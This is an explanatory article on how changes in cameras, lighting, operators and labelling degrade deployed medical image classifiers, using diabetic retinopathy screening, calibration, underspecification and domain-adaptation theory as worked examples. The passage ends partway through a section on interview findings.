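# Distribution drift between lab and field: how changes in hardware, environment and people affect deployed image classifiers

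## What changes between the laboratory and the field

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each possible label, such as 0.83 for "diseased". Developers build one from a large set of pictures that people have labelled, adjusting the program's internal numbers (its weights) until the scores agree with the labels. They don't specify what a diseased retina or a blighted leaf looks like, so the finished program, called the model, relies on whatever visual features occurred with each label in that set. Many of these features will be signs of disease, but some may come from the tint of a particular lens or the way one technician centred the eye. If the lens or the technician changes, accuracy can fall even though the disease looks the same to a doctor. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

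The accuracy figure in a paper or brochure usually comes from held-out images, a random part of the developers' own collection that they set aside before training and use to test the finished model. This test can detect mere memorisation of the training examples, but not dependence on something the whole collection shares, because the held-out images share it too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the test as a guarantee only about future data from the training source. The team trained ten retinal classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. How well the models separated diseased from healthy eyes varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test set (one-sided p = 0.007). This result comes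 from one unfamiliar camera type and a small sample, but the developers could not have used the ordinary test to know which of the ten models to install.

Image collections also differ more recognisably than people expect. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports a neural network that learned to tell which of three large collections a photograph came from, with 84.7% accuracy on held-out images, compared with about 33% for guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that researchers have since run the same test on other collections, including 15 public sets of brain scans. The test shows that collections differ recognisably but does not identify the cause, which could be subject matter as easily as cameras.

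### One eye photograph, from patient to referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About 23% of people with diabetes have it (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*). Early treatment can save sight, so clinics regularly photograph the retina. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, grades these photographs without a doctor. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*) tested it on 875 inpatients of a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 555 (63.4%) received a grade. The software rejected 228 patients' pictures (26.1%), and staff could not get any pictures of the other 92 (10.5%).

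The pupil is the first thing that can affect the picture, because the camera's light has to enter and leave through it. The Karlsburg team measured pupils in 141 patients and used each patient's narrower one. The mean was 4.28 mm in patients who got a grade, 3.49 mm in those whose pictures were rejected and 2.65 mm in those with no pictures. *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* explains that diabetes itself makes a small pupil more likely, by damaging the nerves that widen it. Eye drops widen the pupil, but that review cites a study in which 9.4% of patients declined screening because of the wait and the expected discomfort. The Karlsburg staff used no drops. Training pictures from a clinic that does use them will be taken through wider pupils and will probably be brighter.

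Without dilating drops, the pupils need a dark room to widen enough for a photograph. *Nonmydriatic Photographic Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Pregnant Patients with Pre-Existing Diabetes* describes a protocol that keeps the room lights off, blocks daylight and gives the pupils one to two minutes to widen, because the camera needs them to be at least 3.8 mm. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* describes an Indian programme that allows four to six minutes. A busy clinic may not have the blinds or the time. Room light can also spoil the picture directly. Three of the 18 studies in the review by Tran and colleagues reported uneven exposure or stray light at the edge of the image, and one team used a light-tight cloth to keep the light out. Even a dark room does not guarantee usable images. In another of those studies, a trained technician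 took all 1,432 photographs in a dark room, and only 69% were good enough to analyse.

The results also depend on the operator, who has to line up the eye and get the patient to hold still. One of the Karlsburg operators was a medical student. The software rejected 46.9% of the student's pictures on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break caused by the pandemic, it rejected 18.8%. This is limited evidence, from one student and 86 patients, but it fits the expectation that operators improve with practice.

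The hospital had two cameras, a Topcon and a Zeiss. Staff got no image from 40% of the 47 patients they tried to photograph with the Zeiss, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Hunfeld and colleagues tested one factor at a time, so the patients' age or the operator's skill may explain part of the gap. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists relevant differences between cameras in field of view, focusing and the minimum pupil size needed without drops, which ranges from 3.5 to 4.0 mm. The American label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, names only the Topcon NW400. Other programmes use more than one type of camera. The Indian programme had a benchtop camera in its clinics and a smartphone-based camera in the community.

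Software also processes, stores and exports the picture between the camera's sensor and the classifier. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported one retinal scan in three ways and ran the same model on each version to trace the layers of the eye. The model traced one version correctly, left gaps in the retina on another, and missed a membrane altogether on the third. The versions differed only subtly at the pixel level.

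Some clinics then check the quality of the image. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* gives typical criteria: 90% of the blood vessels are identifiable, the field is wide enough and properly centred, no shadows or reflections disturb the reading, and the exposure is neither too high nor too low. A bad picture gets no result if the check is strict, and a result that may be wrong if there is no check. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* describes a deployment without a check, in which neither the algorithm nor the human grader could label an image "ungradable".

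The classifier gives a score to each picture that gets this far, and the clinic refers the patient to an eye doctor if the score is at or above a threshold. Developers normally choose the threshold using their own images. If a new camera takes slightly darker pictures and every score comes out a little lower, the clinic will refer fewer people even though the threshold hasn't changed.

Good conditions can prevent most of these losses. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* describes a screening programme that also used a Topcon NW400 without drops. It kept the lighting identical, and 1,992 of its 1,996 images were gradable. The difference from Karlsburg cannot be attributed to lighting alone, because the programme used different grading software, had different patients, and counted images rather than patients.

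### Hardware, environmental and human drift

Nearly all the variation along that chain was in the equipment, the surroundings or the people. Hardware drift is a change in the camera, lens, sensor or scanner, or in the software that processes the image. Environmental drift is a change in the subject's surroundings, such as light, weather, background or season. Human drift is a change in how people collect, select or label the images. The three names come from interviews with developers, which Sambasivan (2021) summarizes in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*. Usage varies, and Ong and colleagues apply "hardware drift" to upgrades of the processors that run a model.

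Human drift includes changes in labelling, which are easy to overlook because the images stay the same. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls this annotation drift and traces it to new team members and new labelling procedures. For example, two graders with different thresholds between mild and moderate disease can give the same photograph different labels.

A photograph taken with the ceiling lights on fits two of the definitions. It is environmental drift because the light is part of the surroundings, and human drift because somebody left the lights on. The picture will look the same in either case, with a narrow pupil and perhaps a pale rim of stray light, so the two have to be told apart by the remedy. If the room has no blinds and three other people are working in it, the clinic needs a different room or a cloth. If the switch is by the door and the operator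 forgets to turn it off, the operator needs training. The three names are most useful for identifying a cause that someone can fix, and a single bad picture may have more than one cause.

Drift also varies in when it begins. Setting drift is present from the first day of use, because the place of use differs from the place of training. Temporal drift arises after deployment, as equipment, conditions or practice change. Any of the three kinds of drift can take either form. A clinic that opens with a camera the developers never used has setting drift in its hardware, and replacing that camera two years later introduces temporal drift. The student who lost the skill over 196 days is a temporal case of human drift. Popular definitions often omit setting drift. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?*, for example, covers only performance that declines over time. A monitoring system that follows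 this definition by comparing each month with the first would miss setting drift, because the drift already affects the first month.

Drift in this sense is a change in the data. It does not necessarily harm the model's performance, and only measurement can show whether it has. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) also counts a change in the data as drift whether or not the model's performance changes.

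### Measuring the harm

The table shows results for 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom have retinopathy severe enough to refer. The left column uses rates from the 2018 trial that supported the US clearance of IDx-DR, rounded from the 87.2% and 90.7% in Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The right column is a hypothetical case in which a new camera lowers every score by the same amount, while the patients, model and threshold stay the same.

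| | Developers' camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 87 | 70 |
| Diseased and missed | 13 | 30 |
| Healthy and left alone | 819 | 877 |
| Healthy but flagged | 81 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 70% |
| Specificity | 91% | 97% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 87 of 100 and then 70 of 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. With the new camera, the number of missed patients rises from 13 to 30. The overall share of correct answers still rises, from 90.6% to 94.7%, because healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one and fewer of them get a false alarm. The clinic would notice shorter queues at the eye doctor's but not the 30 sick people it sent home.

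AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a uniform drop in scores does not change it. (The 0.96 assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.) A study that reports only AUC can therefore miss all the damage shown in the right-hand column.

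Checking calibration would reveal this shift in scores. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Among patients who score 0.20, for example, about 20% should be ill. If the new camera gives those same patients 0.10, about 20% are still ill, so the score now understates their risk. Real data also show that a model can have a stable AUC but poor calibration. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one whose AUC held steady on outside patients (0.849 before, 0.861 after) while its calibration was poor, probably because the populations differed. Two of the ten retinal classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues had similar calibration on all four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

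All of these figures depend on a reference standard, the diagnosis that a study treats as correct. Hunfeld and colleagues used two. IDx-DR graded the disease too mildly in 4.8% of analysable patients when compared with a doctor's examination of the eye through a widened pupil, but in 0.9% when compared with doctors' readings of the same photographs. Some of the damage probably lay outside the frame, where neither the software nor the doctors reading the photographs could see it. A study that uses only photographs for its reference standard will miss errors of this kind.

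Leaving out patients without a result also hides errors. If the quality check rejects the pictures of 25 of the 100 diseased patients in the table, and the classifier flags 87% of the rest, it finds about 65 of the 100. A paper that counts only gradable images will still report a sensitivity of 87%. At Karlsburg, both sensitivity and specificity fell when the team counted every patient. The missing patients were not a random sample. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% yielded no image. The figure for the right eye was similar, at 32% of 68 patients, but was not statistically significant.

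External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that played no part in training. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, found that medical imaging studies use the word inconsistently, so readers have to check what each paper means by it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reserves "internal validation" for testing on unseen cases from the same dataset, which is the same as a held-out test. Older external tests gave mixed results. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data, 24% of them by more than 10%. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, whose externally tested studies date mostly from 2018 and 2019, reports an average fall of 6%, with single results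 ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. Because this range is so wide, a hospital about to install a model cannot tell from the held-out result how much the model's performance will change.

### Kinds of evidence

An external test measures a drop in accuracy but seldom reveals the cause, because the camera, the surroundings and the people usually all change at once. Attributing the drop to one cause requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers photograph the same subject with different cameras or under different light. Studies of operators and graders isolate human effects in a similar way, by comparing people who photograph or label the same kind of case. Theoretical work identifies which changes in an image must cause a classifier to make errors and which need not. Interviews with developers and hospital staff reveal failures that nobody had thought to measure, but not how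 common those failures are.

Studies of deployed systems examine how a model performs in a working clinic. For instance, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics and found social and environmental factors that affected the model's performance. Monitoring studies test whether anyone could detect drift as it happens, before new diagnoses are available for comparison. Tests of remedies measure how much of the lost accuracy returns after broader training, image correction or retaking the picture.

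## Theory: how a changed image becomes a wrong answer

Probability theory classifies shifts by which part of the data changes. Write x for an image, y for its label, and P(x, y) for the probability of meeting that image and that label together. Developers fit a classifier to the P(x, y) of their own collection, and distribution shift means that the clinic has a different one. The probability splits into two factors in either of two ways:

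P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y)

P(x) is how common each image is. P(y given x) is how likely each label is for a given image, which is what the classifier's score estimates. P(y) is how common the disease is, and P(x given y) describes what pictures of diseased and healthy eyes look like. A change in the world often alters only one of the two factors in an equation. Which equation isolates the change depends on whether the image determines the label or the disease determines what the image looks like.

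### Which factor changes

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, settle this with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from cause to effect. They add a third quantity, z, for the true state of the patient's body, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of z, so an arrow runs from z to x. The label's place in the diagram depends on whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If it could, the image causes the label (z → x → y), as when a doctor assigns a grade by looking at a photograph. Editing the photograph would not have changed a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image (y → z → x).

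The Karlsburg study of IDx-DR used both kinds of reference standard, doctors' readings of the photographs and an examination of the eye itself. Many labels are harder to assign to one kind. Castro and colleagues give the example of labels taken from radiology reports, which may rest on blood tests as well as on the scan.

Each diagram splits the probability into three factors, and each type of shift is a change in one of them.

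| Type of shift | Diagram | Factor that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | z → x → y | P(z) | The clinic's patients are older |
| Annotation | z → x → y | P(y given x) | New graders use a stricter scale |
| Prevalence | y → z → x | P(y) | The disease is more common |
| Manifestation | y → z → x | P(z given y) | The same disease affects the body differently |
| Acquisition | either | P(x given z) | The clinic has a different camera |

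*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines the terms used in the general machine-learning literature. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y given x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x given y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y given x) changes. These definitions apply to both setting drift and temporal drift, because each compares two distributions, whether from two hospitals or two years.

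A new camera often changes P(y given x), the probability of a diagnosis given the image, so the change is not covariate shift even though the disease stays the same. Suppose a patch of a certain darkness was always a haemorrhage on the old camera, but the new camera renders healthy tissue equally dark. The same pixels now go with a different diagnosis, although nobody has changed how they diagnose. A correction for covariate shift would be wrong here because it assumes that P(y given x) has stayed the same.

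Some types of shift do more harm than others. Castro and colleagues note that under pure population shift, a model that has estimated P(y given x) correctly remains valid. This holds only if the training images cover the kinds of patient the clinic sees. The model's answers for other kinds of patient may be wrong.

Prevalence shift doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, because diseased and healthy patients look as they did before, but it makes calibration worse. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 30% risk to an image in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. In a hospital where 20% have it, the risk for the same image is 49% by Bayes' rule. Staff who know the new prevalence can easily calculate this correction. Real cases are more complicated, because other things can change along with prevalence. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models of acute kidney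 injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration deteriorated because both the rate of injury and its relation to the predictors had changed.

Annotation shift and manifestation shift have no general correction. Any fix requires knowing or assuming how the grading or the disease has changed, and for annotation shift the only reliable one may be to relabel some of the images.

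### Where hardware, environmental and human drift fit

Hardware drift is mostly acquisition shift. So is most environmental drift, since a bright room or a different background changes the image but not the subject. Weather and season can also change the subject itself. A wet summer that spreads leaf blight changes P(y), which is prevalence shift, and may also darken the photographs.

Changes in people cause several types of shift. A new grader causes annotation shift. An operator who positions the patient differently causes acquisition shift, and *RadEdit* (2023), which builds stress tests for medical image models, lists both patient positioning and markings on the image under that type. People also decide which images enter a collection. Castro and colleagues treat this separately, as sample selection, because a rule can admit some images to the training set and reject others even when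 the patients and cameras are the same in both places. If staff discard blurred scans, the effect resembles acquisition shift, and if they admit patients according to diagnosis, it resembles prevalence shift. Skin-lesion collections with biopsy labels, for example, do not represent moles in general, because doctors take a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious.

Selection does more damage when it depends on both the image and the diagnosis. For example, a teaching collection might keep a scan only if it is sharp or the patient has the disease. Every blurred scan in the collection would then come from a patient with the disease, and a classifier trained on it could use blur as a sign of disease. The selection rule creates this link even if blur and disease are unrelated in the hospital.

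The three drifts do not cover every shift. For example, a clinic can have the same camera and lighting as the developers, and equally skilled staff, but serve older patients.

### Scores move while the threshold stays

Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for healthy patients, and the same curve with mean 2 for diseased patients. The developers set the threshold at 1.645, so the classifier flags 5% of healthy patients and 64% of diseased ones. A software update on the camera then adds 0.5 to every score. The classifier now flags 12.6% of healthy patients and 80% of diseased ones.

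Out of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the clinic now refers 194 to a specialist instead of 109. These include 16 more patients with the disease and about 68 more without it. AUC stays at 0.92. Sensitivity has improved, so a clinic that checked only for missed cases would not notice a problem.

Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the original performance exactly. This is the easiest failure in the theory to repair, but somebody has to notice it and know how far to move the threshold. Real cases have occurred in breast screening after changes of machine and software.

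Shifts in real scores are seldom so uniform. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) compared two versions of each chest CT scan, made from the same raw data with a soft and a sharp reconstruction kernel, a setting that controls how smooth the picture looks. One detector measured the diameter of the same 155 lung nodules in both versions, and this diameter is the score. It changed by 0.27 mm on average, counting increases and decreases alike. These changes moved eight nodules (5.2%) across the 6 mm or 8 mm cut-off that guides follow-up.

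The change mainly affected nodules near a cut-off. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category, and none above 10 mm did. The changes went both ways, so moving the cut-off would have helped some patients and harmed others. The detector's confidence that it had found a nodule did not change measurably, so a check on confidence would have missed the problem. The work is a preprint that tested a single detector, and the percentages may not apply to other detectors.

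### The image loses information

Suppose a blurred lens makes diseased eyes look more like healthy ones, so that the mean score of diseased patients falls from 2 to 1 while healthy patients score as before. AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.76. At the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the classifier flags only 26% of diseased patients, down from 64%. Staff can lower the threshold to 0.645 to flag 64% again, but this raises the false-alarm rate to 26%. Among 900 healthy people, that means 234 needless referrals instead of 45.

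Changing the threshold cannot restore the performance the clinic had before the blur. The blur makes the classifier rank more healthy patients above diseased ones, and a threshold only sets where to cut that ranking.

AUC can fall because the image has lost information or because the model cannot use the information that remains. The blur may have wiped out the small haemorrhages, in which case no software can recover them and somebody must take the picture again. Or the haemorrhages may still be there in a form that the model did not meet in training, in which case a model trained on blurred pictures could do better. One rough way to tell is to give the pictures to an experienced grader. If the grader can still read them, the information has survived.

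Soliman also simulated lower X-ray doses, which make a scan noisier. The noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured diameters, whereas the change of kernel had altered the diameters but not the confidence. Misses remained rare at the noise levels tested, and those levels did not come from a real scanner, so this is evidence that noise brings small nodules closer to being missed, not that it causes the detector to miss them. The results do suggest that a single score for "image quality" is too crude, since the two kinds of degradation led to different mistakes.

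### A shortcut stops holding

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model trained on scans of mostly young patients from a high-resolution research scanner, but intended for an older population scanned on conventional hospital scanners. Scanner and age change together, and the model may learn to use image quality to predict cancer risk. D'Amour and colleagues cite a real skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous.

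Developers would choose such a model because it gets the best result on the ordinary test. If the two bell curves stay the same as before, and 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones in the training collection have an ink mark, the best possible score for that collection adds about 1.1 to marked images and subtracts about 1.1 from unmarked ones. AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.98, and sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate rises from 64% to 90%. The held-out images have ink marks too, so the shortcut also improves the result on the ordinary test.

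In the clinic, patients have no ink marks yet, so every image's score drops by 1.1 points. The model flags 35% of diseased patients, compared with 64% for a simpler model that never used ink. AUC returns to 0.92, and lowering the threshold would correct for the drop in scores. Lowering the threshold doesn't work if the marks are still present but mean something else. If half of all patients have ink marks regardless of disease, AUC falls to 0.82 because the model moves patients up and down the ranking based on marks unrelated to disease.

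The ink contained information that the lesion's appearance did not. A doctor may have drawn it after feeling the lesion or hearing the patient's history, so the most accurate classifier for that collection has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which accuracy in the laboratory conflicts with sound behaviour in the field, and better training on the same images only strengthens the dependence. Tests on images from other places have found shortcuts in real data as well.

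### Models that tie in the laboratory and part in the field

A model can also make avoidable errors. Suppose the training images contain a real sign of disease and a feature that happens to accompany it, and a model could reach the same accuracy using either alone. Which one it learns to use may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly equal held-out accuracy.

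D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Pairs like these fit the early data equally well, but the researchers found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

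One image experiment of this kind compared the ten retinal classifiers that diverged on an unfamiliar camera. A larger one used 50 copies of a common network, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with only the random seed changed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The copies that did best on the ordinary test were not reliably the best on the pixelated one.

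A bigger network, pre-trained on about 300 million images, did much better on the pixelated photographs, with 55.5% accuracy. Its copies still varied about nine times as much there as on the ordinary test. These models date from 2020, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the result suggests that more data alone would not make the copies interchangeable.

If a shortcut is structural, all copies should depend on it and fail alike, whereas an underspecified procedure should produce copies that disagree. Pairs of the 50 copies gave different answers for 51% of images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 24.5% for the same kinds of object in ImageNet. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. When two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error on ObjectNet must be at least 25.5%.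 Low disagreement does not show that error is low, since copies may share a shortcut.

### A ceiling on field error

How bad can things get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for any classifier h that chooses between two labels:

field error of h ≤ laboratory error of h + ½d + λ

The laboratory error is the ordinary test result. The divergence, d, measures how different the two sets of images are for a family of classifiers, such as all the versions of one network with different weights. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of laboratory images and some fraction of field images. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of laboratory error and field error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

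To prove the bound, call that best classifier h*. In the field, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its field error is at most the field error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher in the field than in the laboratory. In the laboratory they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their laboratory errors. The field error of h is therefore at most its laboratory error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the laboratory and field errors of h*.

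Suppose h errs on 5% of laboratory images. Among all pairs of classifiers, the largest change in disagreement is from 2% of images in the laboratory to 32% in the field, so ½d is 30%. The classifier with the lowest combined error errs on 1% of images in the laboratory and 3% in the field, so λ is 4%. The field error of h is then at most 5% + 30% + 4% = 39%, and it may be far lower.

Different kinds of shift can affect different terms. If the images stay the same but new graders in the field label 20% of them differently, the divergence is zero. But any classifier must be wrong about each of those relabeled images in either the laboratory or the field, so λ is at least 20%. When λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both places, so training in the laboratory cannot be expected to produce one.

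Ben-David and colleagues wanted a measure of divergence that could be estimated from unlabelled images. The estimate comes from training a second classifier to tell laboratory images from field images. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the divergence. The network that told three photograph collections apart had much the same task.

Modern networks can tell old pictures from new ones too well for the bound to be useful. If the new camera prints a small logo in the corner of each picture, the family contains one classifier that labels a picture "diseased" when the logo is present and "healthy" otherwise, and another that labels every picture "healthy". These two classifiers agree on every old picture and disagree on every new one. Half of d is therefore 100%, so the bound on field error is at least 100%, even for a model that ignores the logo and is as accurate as before.

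Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, give three reasons why nobody can simply fill in the numbers:

- Computing λ requires labels from the field, and with those one could measure the field error directly.
- The divergence is a maximum over every pair of classifiers. No one can search all the pairs in a large network, and a partial search gives too small a value, which makes the ceiling invalid.
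- Estimating the divergence from a finite number of images adds a further term that grows with the flexibility of the network. In the formula of Ben-David and colleagues, a network with a flexibility (VC dimension) of one million and 100,000 images from each place gives a term of about 62, where anything above 1 is useless.

Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 published bounds of this general type and marked none as fully computed in the paper that proposed it. They then computed four on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They constructed the lab and field data so that the theory's assumptions held, but all four bounds exceeded 100% error. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. Even then, the tightest bound needed field labels, and the guarantee covered an average over many random variants of a network rather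 than the single network a clinic would install.

The bound has mattered more as a guide to designing methods. Many methods try to shrink its first two terms by training a network to process images so that those from the laboratory and the field look alike, while still classifying the laboratory images correctly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that this can fail because of the remaining term, and derives a minimum for that term. Suppose half the laboratory patients and a tenth of the field patients have the disease. If the processed images are distributed identically in both places, any classifier flags the same share of patients in each, so its error rates in the laboratory and the field must add up to at least 40%. Castro and colleagues likewise caution that such adaptation can do harm when prevalence changes.

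### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal field accuracy

A new clinic has many images but few confirmed diagnoses, and it is hard to estimate a classifier's accuracy from images alone. To see why, suppose every retinal photograph is either spotted or clear, and the classifier flags the spotted ones. Of 1,000 laboratory photographs, 200 are spotted, and 160 of those come from patients with the disease. Of the 800 clear photographs, 40 come from patients with the disease. The classifier therefore flags 40 healthy patients and misses 40 diseased ones, an error rate of 8%.

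In the field, 400 of 1,000 photographs are spotted. At least three explanations fit.

| What happened | Diseased patients | Missed | False alarms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, for comparison | 200 | 40 | 40 | 8% |
| The patients differ, but spots mean what they did (covariate shift) | 350 | 30 | 80 | 11% |
| The disease is more common, but looks the same (label shift) | 467 | 93 | 27 | 12% |
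| Dust on the lens adds spots to a quarter of clear photographs (acquisition shift) | 200 | 30 | 230 | 26% |

The clinic would have the same 400 spotted and 600 clear photographs under each explanation. Ten thousand more would make the estimate that 40% are spotted more precise, but would not help the clinic tell which explanation is correct. The right response depends on the explanation, and ranges from hiring another eye doctor to wiping the lens.

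Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, field accuracy can be determined if and only if the laboratory data, the field images and some assumption about the shift together leave only one possible P(y given x). It is enough to assume label shift, or to assume covariate shift with field images that resemble some of the training images. No method works under both assumptions unless the user specifies which one applies, and in the paper's example the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier.

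Estimation can still work in practice. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that finds a confidence cut-off on laboratory images and takes the share of field images above it as the estimate of accuracy. Across their benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method depends on confidence falling as errors rise. If the classifier scores a speck of dust as confidently as a haemorrhage, the method will fail, and nobody will be able to detect the failure from the unlabelled images.

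Labels from the field can resolve this problem, and a modest number can be enough. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, such as "healthy or diseased", when a single answer would be too uncertain. The list should include the true label for, say, 90% of healthy patients and 90% of diseased patients. Always listing both labels would meet this target but would give no information about the patient. They prove that, if the shift is unrestricted, no rule without field labels can guarantee 90% in both groups and also keep its lists as short as possible.

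The proposed remedy is an audit, in which staff establish the true diagnosis for some field patients and reset the cut-offs accordingly. For two labels and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 42 patients with the disease and 42 without it before the audit can set a useful cut-off. If one patient in ten has the disease, staff must diagnose about 420 people, in the order they arrive, to find 42 who have it. Halving the permitted error in the cut-off roughly quadruples the number of diagnoses needed.

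## Interviews: what developers and hospital staff report

When a classifier starts to flag twice as many patients, the clinic cannot tell from unlabelled images whether the patients have changed or the lens is dusty, but whoever cleans the lens may know. Interviews collect this kind of knowledge. The division of drift into hardware, environmental and human comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with 53 people who build AI for uses where an error can hurt someone, such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection.

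The team, from Google Research, held the interviews by video between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Of the 53 practitioners, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa. Computer vision was the main technology of 21, and 19 worked in health. Nearly all were engineers, company founders or researchers, so their accounts of what nurses and patrollers did are second-hand. (Beede and colleagues got the other side of the story from nurses in Thai eye clinics.)

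The paper studies "data cascades", problems in the data that compound and do harm later in a project. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% described at least one. The most common kind came from contact with the physical world, which 29 practitioners (54.7%) described. The share was 62.5% in the US, 56.5% in India and 42.9% in Africa, but these groups are small, and two more accounts from the African group would have raised its share to 57%.

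### Dust, wind and new houses

Three quarters of the practitioners used hardware to capture data. They often collected their training data in-house under controlled conditions, or gave their collection teams exact instructions. The conditions in which the systems were used were different, and one health developer in India described them as "utter chaos".

Most of the hardware examples are mundane. Eye disease models trained on clean images failed in use because of small specks of dust on the images. A developer in Indian healthcare said that errors got through if nobody serviced the eye camera every 12 months. Fingerprints, shadows, poor lighting and pen marks also affected predictions. Another developer warned that a drop of oil or water could blur an image and a model could easily mistake the blur for cancer.

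In India, a system failed to detect traffic violations when a camera moved even slightly in bad weather. The paper does not explain why, but if the model had learned a fixed position for the stop line in the image, that position would be wrong once the camera tilted.

The clearest environmental example comes from a US developer whose model was meant to detect landslides by comparing images from before and after an event. Clouds, new houses, new roads and growing vegetation also changed the images over time, and the model misclassified these changes as landslides. Another US developer, working on clean energy, encountered drift between locations. A model trained on satellite data from the northeastern US did not work at its intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different.

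Sambasivan and colleagues sort their examples loosely. They put poor lighting and wind-blown cameras under hardware, and differences in medical scanning procedure under environment. By the definitions used here, poor lighting is environmental drift and a different scanning procedure is mostly human drift. The paper gives no separate counts for the three kinds of drift, so the interviews cannot show which is most common.

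### Two meanings of human drift

Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "human drift" for social behaviour that alters the incoming data. For example, a new banking regulation can change which data a bank records, so that a feature the model relies on is no longer relevant. A developer who worked on COVID-19 said that a model built on day 1 of the pandemic needed entirely different assumptions by day 100, partly because people had changed how they responded. Another said that a system for tracking whether older adults took their medication stopped receiving data from one user, who had died.

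Here the term means a change in how people collect, select or label the images. The interviews contain plenty of this too, but the paper files it under other headings, mainly conflicting incentives (32.1% of practitioners) and developers' lack of expertise in the field of application (43.4%). Few of the examples involve images, though the same things can happen to a photograph:

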